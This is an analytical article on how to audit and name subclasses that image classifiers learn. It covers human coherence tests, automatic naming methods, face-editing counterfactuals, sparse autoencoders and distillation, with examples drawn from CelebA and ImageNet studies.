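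Laina and colleagues also compared SeLa's and MoCo's groups directly, using adjusted mutual information, where 100 is a perfect match. The two sets of groups scored 44.0 against each other, higher than the 40.7 for SeLa and 37.3 for MoCo against ImageNet's labels. This suggests that different methods find some of the same unlabelled structure. However, a division into 3,000 groups can't fully match ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With equal group sizes and a common way of scaling the score, the highest possible score against the labels is about 93, rather than the 100 possible between two sets of 3,000 groups. That difference is enough to explain SeLa's gap of three points, but only about half of MoCo's gap of seven.

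The results with similar distractors are much less encouraging. If people recognise the right image in a share *r* of trials and guess in the rest, coherence is

$$C=r+\frac{1-r}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=2C-1.$$

For SeLa's groups with a purity of 0.5 to 0.6, changing the distractor lowers coherence from 97.2 to 71.8 per cent and *r* from 94 to 44 per cent. Most other purity bands have lower scores, with coherence of 60 to 65 per cent and *r* of 20 to 30 per cent. The 71.8 per cent may partly be due to chance, because it is based on only ten groups.

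Laina and colleagues suggest that 3,000 groups are too many for these photographs, so images that belong together are split up. Some neighbouring groups did differ visibly. One contained portraits of snow leopards and another showed the whole animal. SeLa also separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, which ImageNet doesn't. But Laina and colleagues didn't test ImageNet's own categories with similar distractors, and people might also do badly at telling two breeds of terrier apart from ten examples, so it's unclear how much of the drop is due to the networks.

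### The same test on groups of women

Similar distractors matter most for subclasses, because all the subclasses of "female" contain women. Suppose an auditor shows someone ten women from one subclass, another woman from it, and a distractor drawn from all the CelebA validation images outside that subclass. About 45 per cent of the distractors will be men. Someone who notices only sex will get those trials right and guess half of the others correctly, so the subclass will have a coherence of 73 per cent even if the network assigned women to subclasses at random. The distractor therefore has to be a woman from another subclass.

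Coherence can then be compared with the attribute proportions. Let *p* be the blond share of the subclass and *q* the blond share of the other women. A participant who always picks the blond candidate if there is exactly one, and otherwise guesses, will have an accuracy of

$$C=\frac12+\frac{p-q}{2}.$$

In the invented subclass A, 60 per cent of the women are blond, compared with 20.2 per cent of the others, which would give a coherence of 70 per cent. In subclass B, where the gap was statistically significant but tiny, coherence would be 51 per cent. Even a subclass with a tenth of the women, all of them blond, would reach only 92 per cent, because some distractors would be blond too. A coherence of 70 per cent, though well below the 97.2 for SeLa, can therefore reflect a fairly strong association with one attribute.

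A subclass can also be meaningful despite low coherence. If a subclass head has filled two subclasses with blond women, someone who goes by hair colour can only tell them apart at chance level. The auditor should test every pair of subclasses (ten subclasses make 45 pairs), merge those that people can't distinguish, and test the merged group against the rest.

CelebA includes multiple photographs of the same person, so a participant may be able to choose the correct candidate by recognising a woman who also appears in the ten examples. To prevent this, the auditor should use a different person for every image in a trial. With 200 answers, a coherence of 70 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about six percentage points, or more if the same participants answer many times. No published study seems to have run this test on the subclasses of a face classifier.

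### Replacing the pictures with words

To measure describability, Laina and colleagues repeated the trials with a short written description in place of the ten examples. When people wrote the descriptions, accuracy for SeLa's groups with a purity of 0.5 to 0.6 was 94.3 per cent, three percentage points below coherence.

For SeLa's least pure groups, participants did better with descriptions than with examples (84.2 against 71.8 per cent). Many of these groups consisted of blurry or grainy photographs. Participants who read "low quality photo" know what to look for, without having to work out what ten blurry pictures of different objects have in common. But for MoCo's groups in the same purity band, examples worked better than descriptions (89.8 against 78.3 per cent). Participants scored 95.6 per cent with ImageNet's category names, lower than with example images from the same categories,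 perhaps because some of the names are obscure.

Laina and colleagues also produced descriptions automatically. A captioning program described each image separately, and they chose the caption closest in meaning to the others in its group and furthest from captions elsewhere:

$$D=\arg\min_{s}\big(\text{average distance from } s \text{ to captions in the group}-\text{average distance from } s \text{ to all other captions}\big).$$

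The second term penalises captions such as "a photo of an animal", which would fit many groups. For SeLa's groups with a purity of 0.5 to 0.6, the automatic descriptions scored 94.5 per cent, as good as the human ones.

These describability scores all come from trials with random distractors, so they don't show that the descriptions can distinguish similar groups. A second experiment suggests that a description can suit a group but often fail to distinguish it from similar ones. Laina and colleagues entered each automatic description of a SeLa group into an image search engine and ran ten of the results through SeLa. In 91.2 per cent of comparisons, the network scored an image found with the group's description as a better match for that group than an image found with another group's description. But it assigned only 7.9 per cent of the images to the correct group out of 3,000. On the groups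 used in the human tests, this rate was 18.4 per cent for descriptions written by people and 12.6 per cent for automatic ones. All three rates are far above chance.

For ten subclasses, an auditor could show participants a new photograph and all ten descriptions, and ask which one fits best. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. If three descriptions all amount to "smiling woman with long hair", this test will show that they overlap, which a test using random distractors from another class would miss.

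### When people name error slices

Some tools search for error slices, groups of images on which a model does worse than average, so that people can describe the failure and fix it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether these descriptions are correct. They used a network that detects everyday objects in photographs and looked at its failures on airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

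Two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, each supplied 20 slices, and 20 random samples of the network's errors served as a baseline. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of these 60 groups. For each group, they looked at 20 images, wrote a hypothesis about where the network underperforms, and marked the images that matched it. This gave 180 hypotheses, with three different students describing each group.

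Johnson and colleagues then used CLIP to find images that might fit each description, and checked by eye whether they did. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough images to decide (at least 15 each) for 136 hypotheses.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Average matching images, of 20 |
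|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Both tools did better than random errors, but only Domino's advantage was statistically significant. The true rates may be slightly lower, because the check used the same test set that the tools had searched and could have included some of the images that inspired a hypothesis.

Participants found the two tools' slices equally consistent, with about 13 matching images out of 20, but their hypotheses were correct much more often with Domino. Within the tools' slices, the number of matching images was almost uncorrelated with whether a hypothesis was correct (0.06) and with the size of the drop in accuracy (0.08). When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60 per cent of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 per cent overall.

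Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the tools favour misclassified images. Every image in a slice can fit the description even though the network correctly classifies most images that fit it, as in Plumb and colleagues' example of zebras with people.

An auditor who looks only at the 20 images with the highest probability of belonging to a subclass could make a similar mistake. The women in those images might all be blond and photographed against white walls, even if most women in the subclass are not. The auditor should therefore name the subclass after looking at a random sample of its images.

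People also disagreed about the names. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25 per cent of the tools' slices, including one that showed broccoli on pizza, and all three gave different descriptions for 30 per cent. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on one person's answer. A group can still be meaningful when people disagree about its name, since a group of smiling blond women fits at least two names.

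Even an accurate name can be too broad. *VLSlice* (Slyman, Kahng and Lee, 2023) presents a tool for finding groups of images that a model like CLIP associates with a chosen word. In one example, the tool found a group of people with glasses whom the model associated with "CEO" more strongly than other people. Everyone in the group also looked masculine, and a search for similar images with the opposite association found feminine-looking people with glasses. "Glasses" described every image in the first group but was misleading about what set the group apart. Slyman and colleagues argue that automatic clusters can't match human concepts perfectly, so people need to merge, split and extend them.

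The same check would work for a subclass named "women with glasses". The auditor can compare the women with glasses in this subclass to those in the other nine. If those in the other nine are all older, a better name might be "young women with glasses".

### Where automatic names come from

Recent methods use a model that can process language, rather than a person, to name the subclasses. They differ mainly in which words they allow and how they choose among them.

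Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, used almost the same task as Müller and colleagues, with CelebA's "Male" label as the class. But their network is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the other 39 attributes and then predicts sex from those predictions alone. Their method clusters the images that the network got wrong according to the predicted attributes. To name a cluster, it sets each attribute to "absent" and then "present" and measures how much the image's cluster membership changes:

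$$\text{effect}_i(x)=(1-\hat c_i)\,D(P_{i=0}\,\|\,P)+\hat c_i\,D(P_{i=1}\,\|\,P).$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability that image *x* has attribute *i*, *P* describes the image's membership of the cluster, and $P_{i=0}$ and $P_{i=1}$ describe it after the change. *D* measures how much two probability distributions differ. The cluster's name lists the attributes with the largest average effect and whether each is mostly present or absent.

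Konforti and colleagues looked for two known groups, blond men and women with heavy make-up. Among the ten most typical images of the best-matching clusters, 92 per cent belonged to the right group with one training method and 84 per cent with another. Across the whole clusters, the figure was 66 per cent with both methods. Someone who saw only the top ten images would therefore think the clusters matched the groups much more closely than they do.

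The method named one cluster of misclassified men "blonde hair" and "no big nose". About 1.5 per cent of CelebA's men and 22 per cent of its women have this combination, so the name plausibly explains the errors. For clusters that matched neither known group, Konforti and colleagues could judge the names only by looking at examples. The method can only use the 39 attributes in its names, and it doesn't apply directly to an ordinary classifier, which has no layer of predicted attributes.

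*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds words associated with a class without a list of attributes or any photographs. A language model fills the blank in "a picture of a …", an image generator draws the result, and the method adjusts the choice of word to raise the classifier's score for the class. The researchers ran it four times on a classifier for blond and non-blond faces, excluding words it had already found. For the blond class, it found "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

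None of these words refers to hair. "Woman" and "girl" do show that the classifier associates blond hair with women, which is the bias researchers usually look for in this task. "Person" and "head" fit every face in CelebA and may appear only because the method had to find four different words.

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only the classifier's output probabilities. One language model suggests how to improve an image-generation prompt, another rewrites it, and the process repeats until the classifier reliably gives the desired answer for the generated images. This could help an auditor who can't see inside a commercial classifier, but the method favours things that are easy to name. For example, it struggled with howler monkeys, where the classifier seemed to respond to foliage textures that are hard to put into words.

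DEXTER and UNBOX name what a classifier associates with a whole class. To name a subclass, an auditor could use either method to maximise the probability of "female, subclass 3" instead of "female", although neither study tested this. The auditor should also raise that probability relative to the other nine female subclasses, because otherwise "woman" might be the best word for all ten.

*Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space* (Uddin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes each cluster by its average score on a long list of concepts. GPT, a language model, generates the list, and a network learns from CLIP's outputs to score images for each concept. The method then clusters the images by their scores. On CIFAR-10, a cluster of dogs scored high on "living thing", "four-legged mammal" and "wide mouth", and low on "ocean" and "wings".

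The concept list limits the possible names. For CIFAR-100, Uddin and colleagues started with 892 concepts and kept the 422 for which the network's scores agreed well enough with CLIP's. This step is likely to remove a concept that CLIP can't detect consistently, even if the classifier being audited uses it. They acknowledge that CLIP may miss specialised attributes, such as those in medical images.

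Every cluster also gets a name of this kind, because some concepts always rank highest. Suppose a random subclass contains 1,141 women and the scores have a standard deviation of 1. Each concept's average will typically differ from the class average by 0.03, but the highest of 422 independent averages will be about 0.09 above it. The resulting name will look as definite as any other. In subclass A, by comparison, blond hair would be about 0.84 standard deviations above the class average. A concept profile should therefore include the size of each difference as well as the top five words.

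### Testing a name on other images

A name may fit the images it was based on only by chance. Suppose someone looks at 20 random women and considers 100 possible descriptions, each true of 30 per cent of all women and independent of the others. There is an 82 per cent chance that at least one description will fit 11 or more of the 20. If that description is "wears earrings", it could be mistaken for a feature of the subclass, even though only about 30 per cent of the other women in the same random subclass would wear them.

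A language model can consider far more than 100 descriptions, so it needs this test at least as much as a person does. The methods differ in how well their authors checked the names:

| Method | Possible names | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Captions (Laina and colleagues) | Captions of images in the group | People choose between two further images |
| CB-SLICE (Konforti and colleagues) | 39 CelebA attributes | Match with known groups; other clusters by eye |
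| DEXTER (Carnemolla and colleagues) | Words known to a language model | Classifier's response to new generated images |
| UNBOX (Carnemolla and colleagues) | Words from a language model's prompts | Match with real ImageNet photographs |
| Concept profile (Uddin and colleagues) | List written by GPT and filtered | Examples only; no test with people |

Carnemolla and colleagues checked DEXTER, a method that writes a report on each class, on 30 ImageNet classes. They took the most important visual cue from each report and added it to the prompt "a picture of a [class]". The classifier recognised 81.1 per cent of the images generated with the cue, up from 64.7 per cent without it. Recognition improved for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. The clearest failure was "rifle", where adding "individuals in dark clothing" lowered recognition by 17 points.

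Adding arbitrary detail doesn't seem to produce this gain. When Carnemolla and colleagues tried descriptions that ChatGPT wrote without reference to the classifier, recognition was only 59.9 per cent. But the new images came from the same generator that helped find the cues. If the generator tends to draw snow whenever a prompt mentions a sled, the classifier may be responding to the snow rather than the sled, and more images from that generator won't reveal the mistake.

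Real photographs are a harder test. Carnemolla and colleagues measured how well the words from UNBOX matched ImageNet's validation photographs of the correct class, on a scale where random words scored 0.03 and the true class names 0.90. UNBOX scored 0.56 for one classifier and 0.43 for another, while DEXTER scored 0.42 and 0.36. The researchers point out that a low score might mean the classifier itself has learned the wrong thing, such as recognising a space bar by the sight of someone typing. This is reasonable, but it makes a low score hard to interpret, because words that accurately describe what such a classifier has learned can score as low as words that are simply wrong.

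On CelebA, the tests of both methods instead measure how much their words help to repair the blond/non-blond classifier. CLIP uses the words to sort the training photographs into groups, and retraining then gives extra weight to groups on which the classifier does badly. Accuracy on the worst group reached 91.3 per cent with DEXTER's words and 90.0 with UNBOX's, compared with 90.0 (± 1.5) when the retraining used the true group labels. Sorting by "woman", "person", "head" and "girl" therefore worked about as well as using the true labels. As with GEORGE's clusters, a successful repair doesn't show that the groups have the right names.

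For a face classifier, an auditor can test names with photographs that are already available:

1. Divide the people in the held-out data into two halves.
2. Show the person or model a random sample from each subclass in the first half, next to women from the other subclasses, and ask what sets the subclass apart.
3. Fix the answer as a written definition, such as "light blond hair covering at least half the head".
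4. Have new participants apply the definition to women from the second half without knowing their subclasses.
5. Compute the attribute proportion and coverage for the named property, just as for blond hair.

Step 5 means that a new name, such as "standing in front of a sponsor's backdrop", no longer needs a CelebA label.

### Categories the model brings with it

A vision-language model asked to name a subclass will usually give a name even when the images have nothing in common. That name may come from the model's training or instructions rather than from the subclass.

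In an example from CelebA, Konforti and colleagues describe a cluster of women whom the classifier had mistaken for men. One rival naming method proposed "native" for the cluster and Domino proposed "man". The researchers blame biases in the models that supply the words. "Native" certainly seems to come from outside the classifier, which had no such label or concept. This is less clear for "man", which is wrong as a description of the women but may reflect whatever made the classifier answer "male".

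Instructions can have the same effect. Carnemolla and colleagues trained a classifier to separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties, and deliberately included too many men in the younger group. A vision-language model described generated images of the younger class, and a second copy of the model wrote a report on possible bias. The report listed skin tone first, then idealised facial features, then a "slight focus" on men. But the instructions for describing the images required the model to mention ethnicity and age whenever the subject was a person, and didn't mention sex. The classifier or the image generator may have favoured certain skin tones, but the report's emphasis on skin tone could also have come from the instructions.

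The human ratings of these reports can't settle the matter. Participants gave them an average of 4.0 out of 5, but they had read in the question whether the training data contained a gender bias, so they were judging whether the text agreed with an answer they already had. In the test with two candidates, participants have to use the description to decide, and they will get fewer answers right if it is vague or mistaken.

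Using CLIP both to name a subclass and to check the name can also give a misleading result. If CLIP associates "professional" with men in suits, it may give that name to a subclass of men in suits and then confirm it by finding more men in suits. Johnson and colleagues reduced this risk by inspecting the images CLIP found, but their method still missed matching images that CLIP ranked too low for anyone to see.

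Shuffled assignments work as a control here too. The auditor can ask the model to name the shuffled groups without telling it they are random. If it produces "confident professional women" for a shuffled group, the same phrase for a real subclass is weak evidence that its members share those attributes. The auditor can then give both sets of names to people and compare how well each set helps them pick out new members.

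A vision-language model could also take the test, choosing between two candidates thousands of times for little money. This would help screen all 45 pairs of subclasses, but a high score wouldn't prove that people can see the difference, because the model might pick up traces of image resolution or compression that no person would notice. Human participants should repeat at least some of the trials, especially for pairs that the model tells apart easily but can't describe.

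## Whether the network relies on the attribute

Even if people agree that the women in a subclass are blond, hair colour may not be why they were grouped together, and it may not affect whether the network classifies them as female.

These are separate questions. The table below uses a network with two subclasses per sex and a photograph of a woman. The network's two male subclasses score 0 and −1 in every case.

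| Edit to the photograph | Female scores | Most probable subclass | Probability of "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 0 | First | 0.86 |
| Edit A | 0 and 2 | Second | 0.86 |
| Edit B | 1 and −1 | First | 0.69 |

Edit A changes the subclass and leaves the class probability alone, while edit B does the reverse.

### Changing only the hair

The direct test of whether hair colour decides the subclass is to change it:

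1. Take held-out photographs of women and recolour the hair, from blond to dark and from dark to blond.
2. Make a control version of each photograph by recolouring the background or clothes, with the same total change to the pixels and the same change in overall brightness.
3. Run every version through the network and record the most probable subclass and the probability of "female".
4. Compare how often the two kinds of edit change the subclass.

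The control is needed because almost any edit will move some images near a border between subclasses. The brightness must match because a network that groups women by brightness would also respond to the hair edit.

Suppose the hair edit moves 340 of 1,000 blond women to another subclass, the control moves 120, and 80 women move both times. Then 260 women move only after the hair edit and 40 only after the control, a difference of 22 percentage points. The standard error for paired results like these is

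$$\frac{\sqrt{260+40-(260-40)^2/1000}}{1000}\approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points, if each photograph shows a different woman.

If the network groups women by hair colour, darkening the hair should move women out of the mostly blond subclasses, and lightening it should move dark-haired women in. If there are two mostly blond subclasses, a woman may move from one to the other after her hair is darkened. Step 4 counts this as a change, but it is poor evidence that the network groups women by hair colour. Recording the total probability of all the mostly blond subclasses before and after each edit helps identify such cases.

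### What face editors change besides the hair

Researchers have edited faces to test classifiers since at least 2019, when Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues measured how small changes to a face affected a smile classifier in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser came closer to the hair-colour test in *Plausible Counterfactuals* (2020). They trained a male/female classifier on CelebA and used AttGAN, a network that redraws a face with chosen attributes, to search for edits that would change the classifier's output, favouring small, realistic-looking ones. The search repeatedly gave men blond hair to change the output to "female" and darkened women's hair to change it to "male".

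Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser then retrained the classifier on data without blond women. In the new examples, a man's probability of "male" dropped even when his hair wasn't blond, and hair colour seemed to matter less for the woman. This suggests that the classifier had learned to use hair colour because so many of CelebA's women are blond. But they illustrate the result with individual faces and don't report how often hair colour changed the classifier's answer. The search could also change several of AttGAN's 13 adjustable attributes at once, including gender.

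*Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets* (2019) found that turning up AttGAN's "Blond Hair" setting also produced blue eyes and long hair. Long hair could easily push a classifier towards "female" by itself, so the edits that Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser used may not have isolated hair colour.

This happens because an editor learns from photographs in which the attributes are correlated. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) avoided generative editors for this reason and used simple colour-shifting rules to change skin tone. Newer editors still have the problem. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes one that, when used to make a CelebA face male, removes make-up but leaves long hair unchanged. An older method changed the classification as intended about 75 per cent of the time,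 partly by adding facial hair to women.

An edit can look natural and still change more than the intended attribute. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), which edited hair colour among other attributes, people saw ten pairs of images and tried to pick the edited one in each. They averaged 5.15 correct answers, about what guessing would give. This is good evidence that the edits left no obvious flaws, but people could also miss an edit that was meant to make the hair blond and turned the eyes blue as well.

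Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, dealt with side effects by measuring them. They had people rate 5,000 faces from an image generator, and used the ratings to find the direction in the generator's internal space along which each attribute varied. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They corrected this by subtracting the part of the hair direction that pointed along other attributes. With two directions of length 1 and a dot product of 0.5, the corrected direction is

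$$v=n_{\text{hair}}-0.5\,n_{\text{gender}},\qquad v\cdot n_{\text{gender}}=0,\qquad v\cdot n_{\text{hair}}=0.75.$$

Moving along *v* still changes the hair but no longer changes the apparent gender, as far as straight directions can describe either.

They then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People rated these images too, so the researchers could discard unclear cases and adjust for unintended changes. The project needed about 520,000 ratings, which took ten hours to collect and cost roughly $6,200 at 1.2 cents each.

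Two classifiers, one trained on CelebA, made more mistakes on women with shorter hair, while hair length made almost no difference for men. Skin tone had no consistent effect. Yet on real photographs of members of parliament, the same classifiers had done much worse on darker-skinned women. Almost none of the lighter-skinned women in those photographs had short hair, so the difference between skin tones could partly reflect hair length.

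The correction covers only attributes that people rated, and Balakrishnan and colleagues came to suspect that earrings, which nobody had rated, also mattered. For hair colour, recolouring the pixels inside an outline of the hair would avoid most of these side effects, because it can't lengthen the hair or change the eyes. If the recoloured image looks slightly artificial, the control image will too.

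Both of the main experiments measured class predictions. Neither can show whether changing a woman's hair would move her to another subclass.

### Edited pairs and sparse features

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically whether learned groups respond to edits, using sparse autoencoders. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, they matched the units of many autoencoders to attributes that people had labelled, then checked whether each matched unit responded when only its attribute changed.

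Flux2, an image-editing model, made the edits. In one set of pairs, a bird keeps its pose and background while one feature changes, such as a plain breast becoming spotted. In the other set, an object such as an umbrella is removed from an everyday scene. A separate classifier flagged doubtful pairs for people to inspect, which left 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. People checked every scene pair that was kept, but not the bird pairs that the classifier had passed. In a later blind check of a sample of those bird pairs, people rejected 10.7 per cent, so perhaps one bird edit in ten is faulty.

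To match units to attributes, Klotz and colleagues used the original photographs and the F1 score, which combines attribute proportion *p* and coverage *c*:

$$F_1=\frac{2pc}{p+c}.$$

The invented subclass A, with an attribute proportion of 60 per cent and coverage of 25 per cent, would score 0.35. Because an autoencoder often spreads one attribute over several units, each attribute was also matched to a group of up to three units. A group counts as active if any unit in it is active.

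The response to an edit is

$$\text{score}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where each Δ is the share of pairs in which the matched units switch on minus the share in which they switch off. The first covers the attribute that the edit adds and the second the one it removes. If the units for "spotted" switch on in 40 per cent of pairs and off in 10, and the units for "plain" switch on in 5 per cent and off in 35, the score is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. The maximum is 2 for birds but 1 for scenes, where the edits only remove things.

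Klotz and colleagues ran the same measurements on an untrained autoencoder and on random activity. The edit score fell almost to zero for both, and the match with labels was clearly lower. Three established measures were worse at separating trained units from these controls. One hardly distinguished trained units from random ones on either dataset, another failed to do so on the bird dataset, and the third gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones.

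The edit scores are averages, so they don't show which individual features passed. The paper also shows the four images that most activated the units matched to certain attributes. All four were correct for "giraffe" and "cone-shaped bill". The units for "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds whether the colour was above or below, and none of the images for "purple underparts", a rare attribute, was correct. The unit for "sports ball" responded to tennis in general, including a picture with no visible ball. Removing the ball from a tennis photograph would expose that mistake, but counting labels might not, because most tennis photographs contain a ball.

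#### Did a good match predict the response?

On the birds, autoencoders whose units matched the labels better also responded better to edits. On the scenes, the correlation between the two was close to zero for groups of units and negative for single units. Even on the birds, as one common type of autoencoder grew larger, its match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 units, but its response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger autoencoder has more units to choose from, so it's easier to find one that correlates with an attribute for some other reason.

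Each point in these correlations is a whole autoencoder of a particular design and size, so the results don't establish whether the units that match best within one autoencoder are also the ones that respond best. That question is closer to what an auditor with ten subclasses wants to know, and the data to answer it should already exist.

Klotz and colleagues also found that units matched to attributes an edit had left alone switched on or off in 21 per cent of cases for birds and 12 per cent for scenes. They describe these rates as low, but an auditor who edits hair should still expect some subclass changes unrelated to hair. The evaluation covers only the features, not class predictions, so it bears only on the first question.

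### A single-concept score that depends on the embedding

The MonoSemanticity Score, one of the measures that failed these checks, is popular because it needs no labels. It is the average similarity between embeddings (feature vectors from a general-purpose network) of the images that activate a unit, with more weight on images that activate it strongly. A high score should mean that the unit responds to a single concept.

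In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (July 2026) found that a unit's score depends heavily on which network supplies the embedding. The average similarity between pairs of images was 0.52 with CLIP and 0.33 with BLIP2, which were both trained on images and text, and 0.07 with DINOv3, which was trained on images alone. A unit that responded to images at random would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. Real units also scored highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3. Even with DINOv3, a unit that responded to a jumble of animals, textures, boats and food scored about 0.3.

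This kind of score would probably start even higher for a subclass of women, because photographs of women resemble one another more than photographs in general do. Subtracting the score of a random group of women, computed with the same embedding, would largely correct for this.

### Removing the subclass information

The second question is whether the class prediction depends on whatever separates the subclasses. A deletion test of this has to be done in feature space, not on the outputs of the subclass head. Deleting the output for any subclass that held most of an image's probability would change the prediction, even if the network had filled that subclass at random. In the first row of the table at the start of this section, for example, deleting the first female subclass lowers the probability of "female" from 0.86 to 0.42, and the answer becomes "male".

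For clusters formed after training, an auditor can shift each image so that its subclass has the same average position as its class:

$$h'=h-\mu_k+\mu,$$

where *h* is the image's feature vector, $\mu_k$ the average for its subclass and $\mu$ the average for its class. The final layer then processes *h*′ as usual. In an ordinary two-class network, the effect is easy to work out. The difference between the two class scores, $s=s_{\text{female}}-s_{\text{male}}$, is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the shift changes it by

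$$s(h')-s(h)=s(\mu)-s(\mu_k).$$

Removing the subclass information changes each member's score by the gap between the class average and the subclass average. If women in the blond subclass average 4.0 and all women average 4.6, each blond woman's score rises by 0.6. A typical member's probability of "female" then goes from 0.982 to 0.990, which is a real effect but would almost never change the prediction. With a subclass head, the relation is no longer linear, so the auditor has to recompute the predictions.

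The shift removes everything that distinguishes the average members of the subclasses, whether or not it has to do with hair. To target hair colour, the auditor can train a linear probe to tell blond women from other women, take its direction *d* (scaled to length 1), and give every image the same position along it:

$$h'=h-\big((h-m)\cdot d\big)\,d,$$

where *m* is the average feature vector of all the images. The probe should learn from women only, since a probe trained on both sexes would partly learn to detect women, and removing its direction would damage the classifier for that reason alone. A suitable control removes a random direction along which the images vary equally. After the deletion, a new probe should do no better than always guessing "not blond". If it still succeeds, some of the information remains and the auditor has to remove further directions.

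Deleting an attribute in feature space can also remove correlated attributes, just as a face editor can change them. If blond women in CelebA also wear more make-up, the probe's direction will partly reflect make-up, and a drop in accuracy could come from removing information about either hair colour or make-up. For attributes with labels, training the probe on equal numbers of blond women with heavy make-up, blond women without it, other women with it and other women without it would reduce this problem.

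Filus and Pokuciński used a similar deletion test on sparse features. They trained a simple classifier on an autoencoder's units, deleted the units with the largest weights for a class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. The test identifies what the new classifier relies on, which isn't necessarily what the original network uses.

Other researchers have altered sparse features and measured class predictions directly. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Interpretability*, 2025) strengthened all of each image's active sparse features in CLIP, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.0 to 68.1 per cent. By their own derivation, this amounts to moving the image further from the average image, so it reveals little about any single feature. Accuracy reached 85.4 per cent when they used the true labels of similar images to choose which features to strengthen.

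They conclude that the features most useful for rebuilding an image's vector need not be the most useful for classifying it. This is plausible, and a good reason not to assume that a prominent feature is important. The jump to 85.4 per cent is weaker support than it looks, though, because most of the gain came from the labels. Using the same labels to adjust CLIP's vectors directly, without sparse features, gave 84.1 per cent.

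### What a better student shows

Müller and colleagues' evidence that the subclasses are useful comes from distillation, not from editing faces or deleting features. In distillation, a small network, the student, learns to copy the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. These probabilities contain more information than the labels, because two faces labeled "female" might get probabilities of 0.86 and 0.99.

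A temperature *T* makes the smaller probabilities easier to learn from by dividing every score by *T* before the softmax. At a temperature of 4, the unedited photograph's subclass probabilities change from 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04 to 0.37, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.18. The student then minimises

$$L_{\text{student}}=\alpha L_{\text{distill}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{class}},$$

where the first loss measures disagreement with the teacher, the second measures disagreement with the labels, and α sets the balance between them.

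With two classes, the teacher supplies one independent number per image, since the two probabilities add up to 1. Splitting each class into ten subclasses raises this to 19. On CelebA, the student's error rate was 2.05 per cent with labels, 1.83 with ordinary distillation and 1.70 with subclasses.

The last gap, 0.13 points, is about 26 photographs in the validation set. If the spreads over three runs (0.12 points with subclasses and 0.05 without) are standard deviations, the gap is about one standard deviation of the subclass result, and its standard error is

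$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12^2+0.05^2}{3}}\approx 0.075,$$

and with so few runs the 95 per cent interval extends from about 0.13 points worse to 0.39 points better. Müller and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of temperature and α for each kind of distillation. Choosing the best of several noisy results flatters both methods, but it flatters the noisier one more. About ten runs of each method, with the settings fixed beforehand, would have a good chance of detecting a true gap of 0.13 points.

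The gain on CIFAR-2x5 is much clearer, with 91.4 per cent accuracy (spread 0.2) compared with 90.1 (spread 0.1) for ordinary distillation. So subclasses probably can help a student. But Müller and colleagues didn't train a student on an arbitrary split for comparison, so it's unclear whether subclasses help because they are meaningful.

Another of their experiments suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on whether anyone can name the subclasses. On MNIST, they trained a student on only the relative probabilities of the subclasses within each class, without labels or the teacher's probabilities for the two classes. The student still learned to tell the classes apart, with an error rate of 2.06 per cent. Subclass probabilities evidently also carry information about the class, which could help a student.

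### Gains from subclasses nobody named

LELP, Loo and colleagues' method for splitting classes along randomly rotated directions, comes close to the missing comparison. They describe the structure within a class as semantically meaningful but don't claim that any one subclass corresponds to an attribute.

The table gives the student's accuracy on three tasks: classifying CIFAR-100 images by whether their category number is even or odd, predicting the star ratings of Amazon reviews, and classifying tweets as positive or negative.

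| What the student learned from | CIFAR-100, even or odd | Amazon ratings | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.80% | 74.51% | 85.82% |
| Teacher's class probabilities | 72.87% | 75.13% | 85.95% |
| Subclass head (Müller and colleagues' method) | 79.23% | 76.23% | 85.93% |
| LELP | 79.91% | 78.08% | 87.00% |

LELP did at least as well as the subclass head on all three. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the subclass head requires a different teacher, but both gained about seven points over ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100.

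LELP chooses directions that exclude whatever affects the teacher's class scores. Moving an image along one of these directions therefore changes its subclass but not the teacher's class prediction, as in edit A. The student still benefits from these subclasses, so a gain from distillation is not evidence that the teacher relies on them to predict the class.

Whether the teacher used the information also makes little difference to the student's performance. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, took the opposite approach, passing on only the parts of the teacher's features most relevant to its output. Their students also improved, though on different tasks.

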